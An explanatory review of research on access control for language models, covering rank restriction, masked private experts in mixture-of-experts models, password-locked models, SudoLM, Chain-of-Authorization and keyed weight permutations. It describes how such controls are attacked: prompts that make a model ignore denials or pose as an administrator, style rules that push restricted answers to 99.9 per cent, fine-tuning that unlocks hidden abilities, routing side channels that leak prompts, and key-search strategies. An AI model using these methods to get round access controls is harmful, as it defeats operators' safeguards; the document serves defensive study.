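The model performed at about chance before any restriction. It presumably did better than chance on the easier MMLU questions, since some cuts lowered its scores significantly. But guessing scores 25 per cent there, so a small model's score has little room to fall. The charts of the suppression experiment show changes in accuracy, and a ten-point loss would bring a model that started at 35 per cent down to chance but leave one that started at 80 well above it.

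The search also protects only the subjects on its list. Medicine might depend on the same terms as chemistry, and a search that never tested medicine would not detect the damage. Some of the apparent selectivity could also be luck, because the search compares many combinations by their scores and its description includes no final check on fresh questions.

Rauba and colleagues found many combinations that suppress the same subject, which they present as flexibility for the operator. It could also mean that the cuts block the model from producing an answer at various points in its computation without removing the underlying knowledge, as many unlearning methods seem to do.

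### Looking for the answer inside the model

To test whether low rank removes an ability or only hides it, the researchers used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict the correct answer from a model's activations. They trained Pythia-1B to judge brackets at many ranks. They then told it to refuse the question and write a poem about the moon instead, and trained a separate probe at each rank on the last layer's activations.

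At rank 512 and above, the model followed the instruction and its accuracy fell almost to chance, but the probe still recovered the answer nearly as accurately as the model had given it under an ordinary prompt. The instruction had therefore changed only what the model wrote. At rank 64 and below, the probe's accuracy also fell almost to chance, as did the model's accuracy under the ordinary prompt. Rauba and colleagues conclude that low rank removes the capacity itself.

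The test is a good way to tell a refusal from a real loss, and the result supports the paper's conclusion for this task. But the loss appears at ranks below 128, the lowest in the policy comparison, and at rank 128 the model still scored 87 per cent on brackets. The probe also detects only simple patterns in one layer, so it could miss information that the model stores in a more complex form or uses in an earlier layer.

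More importantly, the experiment lowered the rank of the whole model, so it provides little evidence about the selective cuts that suppressed chemistry, which left most matrices at or near full rank. A similar probe on those models would better test whether the chemistry knowledge was gone.

### Asking again, and training again

Repeated questions are one of the main reasons Rauba and colleagues give for acting inside the model. If an unwanted answer has probability p each time, the chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is

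1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

so an answer that appears 1 per cent of the time will turn up in 100 attempts with a probability of about 63 per cent. An output filter may catch most of these answers, but it doesn't change how often the model produces them. In an appendix, they argue that with privilege allocation, repeated querying or searching for better prompts "cannot recover suppressed capabilities without escalation".

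This claim is too strong, because a language model normally gives every possible next token some probability at any rank, so the same formula applies to the restricted model. Lowering the rank can still help by reducing p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If p falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is only about 1 per cent. How far p falls for a harmful answer has to be measured by experiment, and a different prompt may raise it again.

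They are more cautious in their impact statement, where they accept that suppressed abilities may return under "adaptive prompting or downstream fine-tuning" and that the method does not guarantee safety by itself. They also acknowledge that such restrictions may have fundamental limits, citing a theorem by Stadler and colleagues. They worry, too, that companies could use the same controls for hidden censorship or discriminatory tiers of access.

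If the allocator is properly controlled, the method can give an unusual execution guarantee. An engineer can check that the server used only the permitted columns and rows for a request. But those columns and rows don't correspond to fixed subjects, so the guarantee limits only how much computation the model uses, not what it can do with it. The guarantee also does not help establish non-interference, because all the training data shaped the columns and rows that every user gets.

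An attacker who steals the complete weights can set every matrix to full rank. A company that publishes a restricted model could delete the unused columns and rows first, and an attacker would then have to rebuild the missing ability by fine-tuning. Rauba and colleagues report no relearning test, so nobody knows whether restoring a suppressed chemistry ability would take a few hundred examples or a billion tokens.

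## Experts switched on by the server instead of a learned router

Access rules based on subject seem to suit mixture-of-experts models better than they suit matrix ranks, because the models' layers are already divided into experts. If a few of those experts handled virology, a company could switch them off for the public and leave the rest on.

### Whether experts have subjects

The word "expert" is misleading. Developers of several open models have reported that texts on different subjects use noticeably different sets of experts, although Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, showed little of this. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, attribute the pattern to how the router calculates its choices. The router multiplies a token's vector by a matrix, so tokens with similar vectors go to similar experts, and the subject affects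 the choice only through the vector. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to many of the same experts in the first layer whether it appeared in everyday text or in code. The choices diverged in later layers, where the vector contains more of the context.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, tested whether each expert has one subject. They split the model's activations into simpler features, found the 20 features that best predicted when each expert would run, and sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, all 20 of its features would fall into one group. In gpt-oss-20b, the average expert's features fell into 11.3 groups, compared with about 16.6 for a random assignment. The experts therefore have some coherence, but much less than the word "expert" implies.

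Training may be part of the reason a learned router sends text on one subject to many experts. Developers usually train the router to spread each batch of tokens evenly over the experts, so that none goes unused. Lasy and colleagues point out that a small batch may cover only a few subjects, so spreading it evenly forces the router to split the text on one subject among many experts.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, describe experts as specialists in small tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting documents. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked at individual neurons and found more specialisation by kind of text. They identified the neurons that contributed most to each of several kinds, including medicine, mathematics and code. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an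 open model from Alibaba, an average of 16 per cent of experts had a disproportionate number of the neurons for a given kind of text. These experts held 83 per cent of the neurons important for that kind alone, and received much more of that kind of text than of others.

So some experts are used more often for certain subjects, but they also hold neurons for other subjects. Switching off the experts used most for medical text would damage the model's performance on other subjects and still leave some medical neurons running. Virology is also much narrower than medicine, and none of these studies found an expert for anything like it.

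Developers can train a model to divide work more cleanly among its experts. In *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026), an extra training objective made each expert specialize in particular domains, while the experts in an ordinary model remained generalists. But a router trained this way still chooses experts based on the text, so people who write prompts can steer it. Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, caution against treating a learned router as a security boundary.

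### When strangers share an expert

In some designs, the requests in a server's batch compete for the same experts. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, studied a method called *expert-choice routing*, in which each expert picks the tokens it scores highest, up to a fixed number

K = B × L × γ / N

where B is the number of requests in the batch, L their length in tokens, N the number of experts and γ the average number of experts per token. With 32 requests of 40 tokens, eight experts and γ = 1, each expert takes 160 of the 1,280 tokens.

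Suppose an expert processes only the 160 tokens that score highest with it, and one user's token ranks 160th. If another user's request adds a token with a higher score, the first user's token drops to 161st and the expert doesn't process it. The token's vector then continues to the next layer without that expert's contribution, which may change the first user's answer.

Three of the four researchers had shown earlier in 2024 that an attacker could use this competition to make another user's answers worse. The other user's text also affects whether an expert accepts the attacker's tokens, so the attacker's own output can reveal something about that text. Yona and colleagues tested guesses against this output and fully recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages.

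Each message was a single common English word, and the conditions strongly favoured the attacker, who had a copy of the model and controlled which requests shared a batch. The model was only the first two layers of Mixtral, fitted with a different router, and the researchers rounded its numbers to make exact ties more likely. They say the attack is not currently feasible against real systems. Their main advice is to prevent one user's data from affecting another's within a batch.

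Removing the limit on how many tokens each expert processes closes this channel. *MASKerade* (2026) uses *dropless* routing, in which each token chooses its experts and every chosen expert processes it, however many others arrive. But limits are also useful, because the busiest expert can hold up all the others. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) studies limits as a way to reduce these delays, and measures how many tokens four models would drop. A company cannot assume the problem is gone just because newer designs avoid it.

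Even without limits, the usual software for AI chips lets the other requests in a batch slightly change the numbers computed for each one, according to *Language Model Security Modules* (2026). The serving program vLLM has a mode that prevents this but processes fewer requests per second. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a repeated test with one prompt and five different batches, in which an ordinary Qwen3 model gave one distinct answer and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave two. These differences are rounding noise and do not carry another user's text, but they make it harder to check whether an access control has changed a model's output.

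Bugs in the serving software are more worrying. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, sent large numbers of valid, overlapping requests to two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. They found 15 potential vulnerabilities, ten of which developers have confirmed. One bug made a request reuse stored results from another user's request, so the model confidently gave a wrong value copied from that request. This bug did not involve the competition for experts, but a server that switches compartments on and off for each request would depend on the same kind of bookkeeping.

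The choice of experts can reveal what a user wrote. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a model to reconstruct 32-token passages using only a record of which experts gpt-oss-20b had used. It got 91.2 per cent of the tokens right. Outsiders do not normally see such records, but experts leave traces in a computer's timing and memory use. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoEcho*, used such traces on a machine they shared with the user to infer private details in healthcare records with 99.8 per cent success.

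Sharing experts among customers saves a lot of memory, and *FaaSMoE* (2026) calls it necessary when one server runs models for many customers. Access control therefore has to work on shared machines.

### A mask that the prompt cannot change

Huang and Singh let a learned router choose experts but not decide who may use them. They freeze a trained mixture-of-experts model and add 16 new experts, the *private pool*, to each of the last two layers. They train only these experts and the part of the router that scores them. The original experts form the public pool. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the additions contain 151 million weights, about half a per cent of the model.

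For each request, the server sets a value τ, which is 1 if the sender may use the private pool and 0 otherwise. It gets τ from trusted metadata, which is information about the request that comes from the company's own identity system and not from the prompt. Every expert e then gets a mask:

m_e(τ) = 0, if τ = 1 and e is private

m_e(τ) = 0, if τ = 0 and e is public

m_e(τ) = −∞, in all other cases

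If z_e is the router's score for an expert, the layer runs the k experts with the highest values of z_e + m_e(τ).

In a layer with two public and two private experts, where k is 1, the calculation might look like this for one token:

| Expert | Router's score | Score if τ = 0 | Score if τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 (runs) | −∞ |
| Public 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −∞ |
| Private 1 | 3.0 | −∞ | 3.0 (runs) |
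| Private 2 | 2.1 | −∞ | 2.1 |

Without a mask, Private 1 would run for anyone whose text produced these scores. The mask gives a denied user Public 1 instead, even if a prompt is worded to raise Private 1's score from 3 to 3,000, because adding −∞ to any finite number gives −∞. Subtracting a finite penalty, such as 10, would not stop that prompt.

The server also has to apply the mask before the layer picks its experts. If the layer picked first, it would choose Private 1 for the denied user, then remove it and have no expert left to run. The private experts' scores would then affect the public output even though no private expert had run. Masking first gives the denied user the same expert that the original model would have chosen.

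Authorised users lose the public experts in those two layers, whereas GRAM adds a module's output to the core's. Huang and Singh chose this strict division because it makes the logs easy to interpret, since any private expert that runs on a denied request is an error. But the private pool has to learn the work of the experts it replaces, and before training it made the model worse than the original at both tasks used to compare them.

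### Denying by default

As a fail-safe default, the server denies access unless the "allow_private" field contains the Boolean value true. It therefore denies access when the field is missing, its name is misspelled, or it contains a number or the word "true" stored as text.

Requests in the same batch can have different permissions, so each one carries its own τ. The server also counts private experts separately for each request and layer, because a total for the whole batch could hide a leak from one request to another.

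The server needs to handle stored results with similar care. As a model processes a conversation, the server stores numbers from the attention layers in a *key-value cache* so that it doesn't have to process earlier tokens again. A private expert in the second-to-last layer changes the input to the last layer's attention, and so changes the numbers stored for that layer. If a denied request reused that cache, it would benefit from the private expert's earlier computation even though no private expert ran for it.

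Huang and Singh therefore tag each cache with the access decision, the model version and a fingerprint of the private weights. Before running the model, the server refuses any cache whose tag does not match the new request. The bug that Zhao and colleagues found shows why this precaution matters. The tagging code, the identity system and the software that applies the mask are all part of the trusted computing base.

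### Three separate claims

Huang and Singh divide the case for their design into three claims and test each one separately.

The first is that private experts do not run on denied requests (τ = 0). This is a guarantee about execution, and it depends on the trusted computing base.

The second claim is that training changes only the private experts and their part of the router. The researchers check that a fingerprint of the frozen weights is identical before and after training. The frozen weights still have gradients, since they contribute to the prediction error, but the optimiser never receives them and so cannot change them.

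Together, the first two claims should give non-interference for the private training data. The public model existed before the private experts were trained on that data, and a denied user gets the public model's calculation unchanged. A hospital could train the private experts on its records and give everyone else a model that had learned nothing from them. The guarantee would cover the model's answers but not its response times, and it would depend on the serving software keeping requests separate.

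The third claim is that the private experts make the model better at a task. For a test with questions x and scoring rule S, the gain is

Δ = average of S(x, private pool on) − S(x, public model)

This can be zero or negative even when access control works perfectly.

### Testing the barrier

The researchers wrote 64 scenarios in eight groups. In some, the user told the model to ignore a denial, pretended to be an administrator, or mentioned the private experts by name. In others, permissions were missing or malformed, a batch mixed authorised and denied requests, a user's permission changed back and forth, or a denied request was offered an authorised user's cache. The scenarios produced 152 access decisions, 56 grants and 96 denials. No private expert ran after any denial.

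On its own, zero failures in 96 denials is weak evidence. If the denials were a random sample of everything that could happen, the true failure rate could still be about 3 per cent. The assurance comes mainly from how the mask works. It never reads the prompt, so the scenarios that vary only the wording could hardly have failed. The tests of malformed permissions, mixed batches and caches are more useful because programmers often make mistakes there.

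The routing code also writes the logs, so an error in that code might affect both the routing and the logs. To guard against this, Huang and Singh attached independent counters, or *hooks*, directly to the 32 private experts. The hooks recorded 931 calls, which processed 11,616 rows, where each row is one token's vector. The logs showed the same number of rows. Huang and Singh acknowledge that this check is not a formal proof and does not cover the lowest levels of the software.

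Heavier traffic would be a harder test, because the faults that Zhao and colleagues found appeared when many requests overlapped and memory ran short. The mixed batches here contained only eight requests. Huang and Singh also make no claim about models that run across several machines, as the largest ones do.

Training Qwen's private pool three times from different starting points never changed the public model's fingerprint. Turning access off and on again restored exactly the same answers on both main Qwen tests. A second model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, also ran no private experts when access was denied.

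A denied request should produce the same answer as the original public model, and it did in the DeepSeek test and one of the Qwen tests. In the other Qwen tests, the answers differed on 15 of 100 questions in one set and 99 of 100 in the other, even though the weights were identical and no private expert had run. Huang and Singh had generated the answers being compared in separate batched runs, so they attribute the differences to numerical and scheduling effects, which fits the behaviour of the same model family in *Inference for Reasoning Models*. In a long answer, one changed token can alter everything after it, so a customer or regulator cannot reliably verify the guarantee by comparing answers. They would need to inspect the code and logs or require a serving mode without this noise.

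### An adapter that did not fully switch off

The researchers also trained a LoRA adapter on the same data. It had almost exactly as many weights as the private pool and modified the public experts in the same two layers. After the main tests, they put the adapter behind a switch meant to disable it for denied requests, and they attached hooks to check whether it stopped running.

| | Calls to the adapter |
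|---|---|
| Access allowed | 2,887,794 |
| Access denied | 1,225 |
| Access allowed again | 2,887,794 |

The switch stopped all but 0.04 per cent of the calls. The remaining calls might have no practical effect, but an execution guarantee requires zero. Only the hooks revealed them. The model's outputs gave no sign of a problem, since restoring access reproduced the earlier answers exactly.

This doesn't show that adapters are unsuitable for access control. Huang and Singh did not trace the calls to a cause, and they limit their conclusion to this implementation. They also designed the private pool around the mask from the start but added the adapter's switch later. A server that never loads an adapter for denied users cannot run it for them. But a busy server has to keep careful track of its adapters. In one of the faults Zhao and colleagues found, SGLang's record of active adapters stopped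 matching the adapters it had loaded, and the program crashed.

### What the private experts learned

The private experts learned *tool use*, which means choosing the right software function for a request and supplying the right inputs, for example calling a weather service with a city and a date. The training examples came from ToolMind, a public dataset. The researchers tested Qwen on 100 other ToolMind examples and on two outside tests, ToolFailBench and CCTU. They tested DeepSeek on a separate set of 100 ToolMind examples.

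| Test | Public model | Private experts on | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ToolMind | 56.0% | 61.0% | +5.0 |
| Qwen, ToolFailBench | 50.7% | 72.0% | +21.3 |
| Qwen, CCTU | 15.0% | 14.4% | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek, ToolMind | 9.0% | 36.0% | +27.0 |

The five-point gain comes from five questions that the model answered correctly only with the private experts. The gain is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level only if one assumes in advance that the experts could only help (p = 0.031). Without that assumption, p = 0.063.

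The ToolFailBench result is stronger. With the private experts, Qwen correctly answered 16 more of the 75 questions that required a tool, a gain of 21.3 points, and it still got right every question that the public version had. When three language models graded the answers without being told which version had written them, the gain was similar, at 18.7 points. Part of the difference may be noise, because the denied run, which used the same weights as the public model, scored 54.7 per cent, four points above the public run. Measured against the denied run, the gain is 17.3 points.

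CCTU contains harder problems with several constraints. Huang and Singh kept 160 of them sealed until they had fixed the model and the analysis, then opened them once. The private experts solved three problems that the public model missed, but failed on four that it solved. Huang and Singh cannot say why the training helped on one outside test and not on the other.

The mask may also have helped the private experts to contribute. On ToolFailBench, the model scored 72.0 per cent when the mask forced authorised requests into the private pool, but 58.7 per cent when both pools were open and the router chose freely. A likely explanation is that the router often kept to the public experts because it had never learned to compare the two pools.

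### What a denied user can still do

The tests support the first two claims well for these two models. A company can add private experts to a finished model, keep them off for particular users, and leave the public model unchanged. That would suit an owner of private records, or a company that sells a specialised skill to some customers.

The mask cannot withhold dangerous knowledge that the public model already has. The public Qwen model could already do over half of the ToolMind task, and the mask withheld only the improvement. If the private pool instead held extra training in virology, denied users would still have access to whatever the public model had learned about viruses. Huang and Singh say that companies should never market a denial as proof that the public model lacks the ability.

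A company could start with a model trained on data with virology filtered out, like the one O'Brien and colleagues built, and put the missing knowledge in the private pool. Nobody has tested whether that pool, which is half a per cent of the weights, all in the last two layers, can hold a whole scientific subject. The experiments used only one private pool. With several, the server would also need a way to choose among the permitted ones, something like Tiwari and colleagues' secure gating.

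Huang and Singh ran no relearning test, but their LoRA comparison is almost as informative. The adapter changed only the behaviour of the public experts, and after training on the same data it scored 70.7 per cent on ToolFailBench, almost as high as the private pool. So anyone who could fine-tune the public model on similar examples could get most of the withheld skill without using the private experts. A thief with the complete weights would not need to fine-tune the model, since they could set τ to 1.

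The researchers did not examine timing or memory side channels. Given what Ding and colleagues found, someone on the same machine might be able to tell when the private pool runs, and so learn that an authorised user is active and perhaps something about their request.

The logs used to prove the guarantee are also sensitive. Nuriyev and Kulp advise operators to protect records of expert choices as carefully as the text itself. They used records from all 24 layers of their model, so a log of two layers would presumably reveal less. The log also doesn't need to show which of the 16 private experts handled each token. Recording only the pool would let an auditor check that denied requests never reached the private experts, and would reveal little about a user beyond their level of access.

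## Keys in the prompt and keys in the weights

Huang and Singh's server looks up each user's permission, so users don't need a secret key. Other designs give approved users a key. Some train the model to respond to a password in the prompt. In a newer design, the *Tiered Language Model*, the key is a list of weights to swap, so it works even on a model the user has downloaded.

### Password-locked models

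In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues hid abilities in *password-locked models* to test ways of finding them, not to control access. AI developers need to know what a model can do, and ordinary prompts may not bring out everything.

Fine-tuning can lock a model's abilities behind a password. The training examples pair prompts that contain the password with a strong model's answers, and prompts that don't with a much weaker model's answers. In one experiment on programming problems, a model with 7 billion weights wrote good code when the prompt contained the password and otherwise imitated a model with 1 billion weights.

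The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, a single good example was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer is short. Training on one subject usually unlocked others, even when each had its own password.

Testers without good examples could often unlock the model by rewarding it for correct answers. This worked badly in mathematics, where the locked model produced too few correct answers to reward. Greenblatt and colleagues also unlocked small models that they had locked from the start of training, rather than afterwards, but this took two to four times as much data.

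The lock is weak because the ability stays in weights that run for everyone. Locking only adds a rule for when to show the ability, so fine-tuning only has to change that rule. People who can only write prompts cannot fine-tune the model, but these locks were not built to resist clever prompts either.

### SudoLM

*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea for access control. It is named after sudo, a Unix command that lets approved users run a program with superuser powers. An approved user puts a key made of ten random tokens in the system prompt. During training, the model learned to prefer a full answer to a refusal for each restricted question when the key was present, and to prefer the refusal when it was absent.

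When medicine was the restricted subject, an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 correctly chose whether to answer or refuse 99.8 per cent of the time. With the key, its medical answers scored 92.5 out of 100, compared with 91.8 for a model fine-tuned on the same material without a lock. Scores on general tests fell slightly. The method was less accurate, at about 95 per cent, when it had to restrict facts about some fictional authors but not similar facts about others.

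Liu and colleagues also tried 30 wrong keys, ten each of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, and the model refused every time. Llama 2, which they also tested, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token keys and nobody will find the right one by luck. But an attacker doesn't need the key if another prompt makes the model behave as if the key were present, and the researchers did not look for such prompts in this test.

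### A learned rule is not a check

In SudoLM, the network that reads the user's request also has to recognise the key, whereas a memory guard sits outside the program it restricts. The key and the request enter the same residual stream, and the decision depends on what the model learned from a few thousand examples. No separate mechanism enforces the rule on an unfamiliar prompt, so the whole model is part of the trusted computing base.

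Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Chain-of-Authorization* how easily such a rule can fail. They trained a version of SudoLM that used permission labels instead of a secret key, then asked it restricted questions as a member of the public. With plain questions, Qwen3-1.7B gave restricted answers 3.7 per cent of the time. When the prompt also included rules about writing style, this rose to 99.9 per cent. The original SudoLM might have done better because its key was secret, but it relies on the same kind of learned refusal.

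*Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) points out that people can guess passwords, extract them from a model, or share them with unauthorized users. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their single fixed key could leak and is hard to update. Replacing it would mean retraining the model.

### Moving the decision out of the model

Several designs leave less of the decision to the model. In Chain-of-Authorization, the server, rather than the user, supplies the credential by adding the user's permissions to the system prompt. The model still enforces those permissions, but before it answers or refuses, it must write down which permission the question needs, which permissions the user has and whether they match.

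Li and colleagues tested whether the model's written check affects its answer by inserting false statements into the check. A false finding that permission was missing raised refusals from 0 to 100 per cent, so the answer does depend on what the model has written. An attacker might therefore try to get the model to write a false "match". Li and colleagues forced only refusals, however, and did not try fine-tuning attacks.

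*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* moves more of the enforcement to the server. For each permission, the server stores an average of the model's activations on sample questions. It refuses a request if the activations are far from the average for the user's permission. In borderline cases, it pushes the activations toward that average and away from the averages for permissions the user lacks. A prompt cannot turn this code off, but it can influence the activations the code measures.

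In Khan (2025), *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, each key unlocks one role, such as coding or mathematics. Code near the end of the model reorders and transforms the final vector, and only the right key lets the model produce normal text. In live use, however, the server returns a fixed message to any request without a key and does not run the model. That ordinary check guarantees that the model won't run without a key, and it doesn't depend on scrambling the vector. Khan accepts that the protection fails if someone removes the added code, and recommends that a trusted server hold the keys.

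Locket also relies on the server to identify the user. The server then attaches a LoRA adapter for each feature the user has not paid for, which makes the model refuse requests for that feature. This is the reverse of a fail-safe default, because the user gets the feature if the server fails to attach the adapter. With GRAM, failing to load a module would withhold an ability.

| Design | Who supplies the credential | What enforces the rule | A result |
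|---|---|---|---|
| SudoLM | User | Trained model | 99.8% correct decisions in medicine |
| Chain-of-Authorization | Server | Trained model, after writing a check | At most 0.3% of attacks succeeded for users with the wrong permission |
| Activation anchors | Server | Server code that changes activations | Attack success fell from about 90% to 9% |
| K-OTG | User or server | Server code around the model | Right key worked on 91–96% of prompts, wrong key on at most 10% |
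| Locket | Server | Refusal adapters that the server attaches | At most 5% of attacks succeeded |

The percentages come from different attacks and models, so they can't be used to rank the designs. Chain-of-Authorization also did worse for members of the public on its smallest model, where up to 9 per cent of attacks succeeded. K-OTG was tested on only 20 examples per task.

### A key that moves weights

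All the server-based designs, and Rauba and colleagues' control over rank, stop protecting a model once an attacker has its weights. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) try to solve this problem in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*. Under their proposal, a company would publish one set of weights that works as an ordinary model for everyone and gains extra abilities for people with a key.

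The key is a list of pairs of components to swap. Each pair is two attention heads or two MLP neurons from different layers. Swapping their weights changes what the network computes.

Suppose the residual stream holds one number and each layer has one neuron. Neuron A adds the amount by which the number exceeds 2, or nothing if it doesn't. Neuron B adds a copy of the number. Neuron A comes first in the public arrangement, and the key swaps the two neurons.

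| Arrangement | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public: A, then B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Keyed: B, then A | 2 | 4 | 6 |

In the real models, the components that move, called the *tier weights*, make up about 5 per cent of the total. The user applies the key before the model reads a prompt, so no prompt can turn the public arrangement into the keyed one, which is a clear advantage over a password.

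A company cannot add such a key to a finished model, because the model has to learn from the start to work with both arrangements of its weights. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped 5 per cent of the weights in Qwen3-8B, its score on the MMLU exam fell from 74.7 to 50.8 per cent.

### Training two arrangements at once

The first stage of training uses only public text. Each batch runs through the model in both arrangements, which gives two prediction errors, L_pub and L_key. The tier weights learn only from L_key. All the other weights learn from an equal mixture:

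½ × gradient of L_pub + ½ × gradient of L_key

El Feghali and colleagues call this *asymmetric joint pretraining*. The public arrangement still contains the tier weights, but training does not adjust them to improve its performance. It therefore learns to rely mostly on the other 95 per cent of the weights, which makes it less sensitive to later changes in the tier weights.

In the second stage, the company freezes the other weights and trains the tier weights on private data, using the keyed arrangement. The training minimises

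L_private + β × KL(public model before ‖ public model now)

where L_private is the prediction error on the private data. The second term, the *KL penalty*, compares the public arrangement's next-word probabilities on public text with those it gave before this stage. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the probabilities drift apart. The main experiments set β at 0.1. A smaller value let the keyed arrangement learn the private data better but changed the public one more.

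The tier weights run for everyone, but in different places, so there is no execution guarantee like the one GRAM gives when a module is off. Strict non-interference also fails, because private data change weights that the public model uses. The penalty keeps this effect small on the public text used to measure it, but does not remove it.

### Spanish, instructions and 400 biographies

The researchers trained models of 180 million and 650 million weights on English web pages, then added different kinds of private ability.

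They trained the larger model's tier weights on 4 billion tokens of Spanish. The keyed arrangement steadily improved at Spanish and stayed about as good at English. The public arrangement did not improve at Spanish or get worse at English. In one example from the smaller model, given the start of a Spanish sentence about a museum, the keyed arrangement continued in Spanish and the public one switched to English.

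They also taught the larger model to follow instructions. Another language model judged the answers, and the keyed arrangement's win rate rose from about 50 to over 85 per cent within 500 training steps, while the public arrangement's fell to about 15. The two final rates add up to about 100, so the judge was probably comparing the arrangements with each other. If so, the 85 per cent measures how the keyed model did against the public one, not how well it follows instructions in general.

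In the third test, the smaller model memorised 400 biographies of invented people, each with an age, profession, hobby and salary. The keyed arrangement recalled them perfectly, and the public one recalled none.

Running both arrangements on every batch roughly doubles the computation needed for pretraining. In separate tests on the smaller model, the researchers ran the keyed arrangement only once every 20 steps, which added about 5 per cent to the computation. The keyed arrangement learned almost as well, and the public arrangement was unaffected. The main experiments ran both arrangements on every batch. The smaller model also needed about 6 per cent more training steps than an ordinary model to reach the same error on public text.

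A version with three keys learned German, Turkish and Spanish in turn. Its tiers are cumulative, so a user with access to Spanish also gets German and Turkish. This suits general clearance levels better than least privilege, since a laboratory with access to the top tier would also get every subject below it, even those it didn't need.

### The three attacks

In their first attack on the model that had memorised the biographies, El Feghali and colleagues gave the attacker half the biographies and no key. The attacker fine-tuned the whole public model on that half, then asked it about the rest. Even after 100 passes through the data, the model answered none of these questions correctly. It did no better than two models that had never been trained on the biographies.

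The biographies are unrelated, so learning half of them could not teach a model the other half. The attack could work only by removing a general barrier between the public arrangement and facts already in the weights. Deeb and Roger recovered facts this way after unlearning had only hidden them, so the attack could have worked here too. The result therefore suggests that the key's protection is more than a learned habit of withholding answers. But the biographies are planted facts, and two unlearning methods looked better than they were when tested on invented birthdays, which were also planted.

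A skill would be a harder test. Training the public model on a little Spanish teaches it grammar and vocabulary that apply to all Spanish, and it might learn them faster if the tier weights already contain them. A tester could compare how much Spanish text the public arrangement needs before and after the private training. If it needed half as much afterwards, an attacker could recover some of the hidden skill. El Feghali and colleagues had both versions of the model but reported the attack only for biographies, because exact answers are easy to score. Deeb and Roger's method would not work for testing a skill, since it needs questions unrelated to one another, which they say are hard to write for an ability such as coding.

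The second attacker knows part of the key. For each portion size, the researchers ran 100 trials in which they applied a random part of the key and asked the model about the biographies. Recall stayed near zero until the attacker knew more than 90 per cent of the key, then rose steeply. The researchers compare this to a cryptographic secret but later caution that it is not a formal guarantee.

The third attacker looked for the tier weights in the published file. Private training had left many of the tier neurons with smaller weights than their neighbours. The researchers told the attacker how many components to look for, and the attacker picked those with the smallest weights. About 54 per cent of the picks were right in the biography model and 52 per cent in a Spanish one, compared with roughly 5 per cent for random picks. In the model with three keys, the best overall attack found 41 per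 cent. An attacker who finds the tier weights still has to work out how to pair them, but has far fewer possibilities to search.

### Why a huge number of keys is not enough

El Feghali and colleagues point to the enormous number of ways to pair the tier components. Even 20 components can be paired in

19 × 17 × 15 × … × 3 × 1 = 654,729,075

ways. The first component has 19 possible partners, the first one left over has 17, and so on.

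An attacker would have to search through these complete pairings only if a partly correct key gave no useful signal. Suppose instead that each correct pair slightly improves the model's predictions. The attacker could try the first component with each of its 19 possible partners, keep the best, and then try the next component with the remaining 17. The whole search would take at most

19 + 17 + 15 + … + 3 + 1 = 100

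tests. The 654,729,075 possible keys would then provide hardly any protection.

The smaller model's key swaps 878 pairs of neurons and two pairs of attention heads. Even if an attacker knew which neurons were involved, the number of possible pairings would have more than 2,400 digits. But if each correct swap gave a clear signal, the attacker could find all the neuron pairs in at most 878², or 770,884, tests. At one test per second, that would take one machine about nine days.

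Nobody has shown that this attack works. A single correct swap may give no visible signal, or may even make the model worse until other swaps are in place. The partial-key experiment does not show whether the attack would work, because it counted correct answers, and a model's predictions can improve for a long time before it gets a whole answer right. Measuring the prediction error for partial keys would be a better test, especially if the attacker chose each swap based on the last result instead of applying random portions of the key.

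Attackers may also have shortcuts that do not involve testing swaps. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet people solve such ciphers for fun by counting how often each letter appears. Each tier neuron was trained in its keyed position, so its weights might resemble those of the layer where it belongs under the key. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) broke several schemes that reorder, rescale or mask weights, because the reordered pieces remained recognisable. Their setting was different, since attackers there can compare the protected models on users' devices with a public relative.

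El Feghali and colleagues say that they have no cryptographic proof, and that an attacker with more computing power could search for the key systematically or study the model's activations. They also say that larger models may leak in new ways. Their experiments used harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities, partly because models that small have no dangerous abilities to test.

### Who holds the key

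The key works somewhat like a capability token. It both identifies the extra abilities and gives access to them, regardless of who uses it. Someone without the key cannot gain that access through a false claim in a prompt, which avoids the confused deputy problem.

An operating system protects its access tokens, so a Unix process cannot give a stranger access to an open file by emailing them its file descriptor number. The key to a Tiered Language Model, however, is just a list that an approved user can copy to anyone. The researchers estimate that it could fit in about 6 kilobytes for the smaller model. Everyone with access to a tier has the same key, so a leaked copy would not reveal who leaked it.

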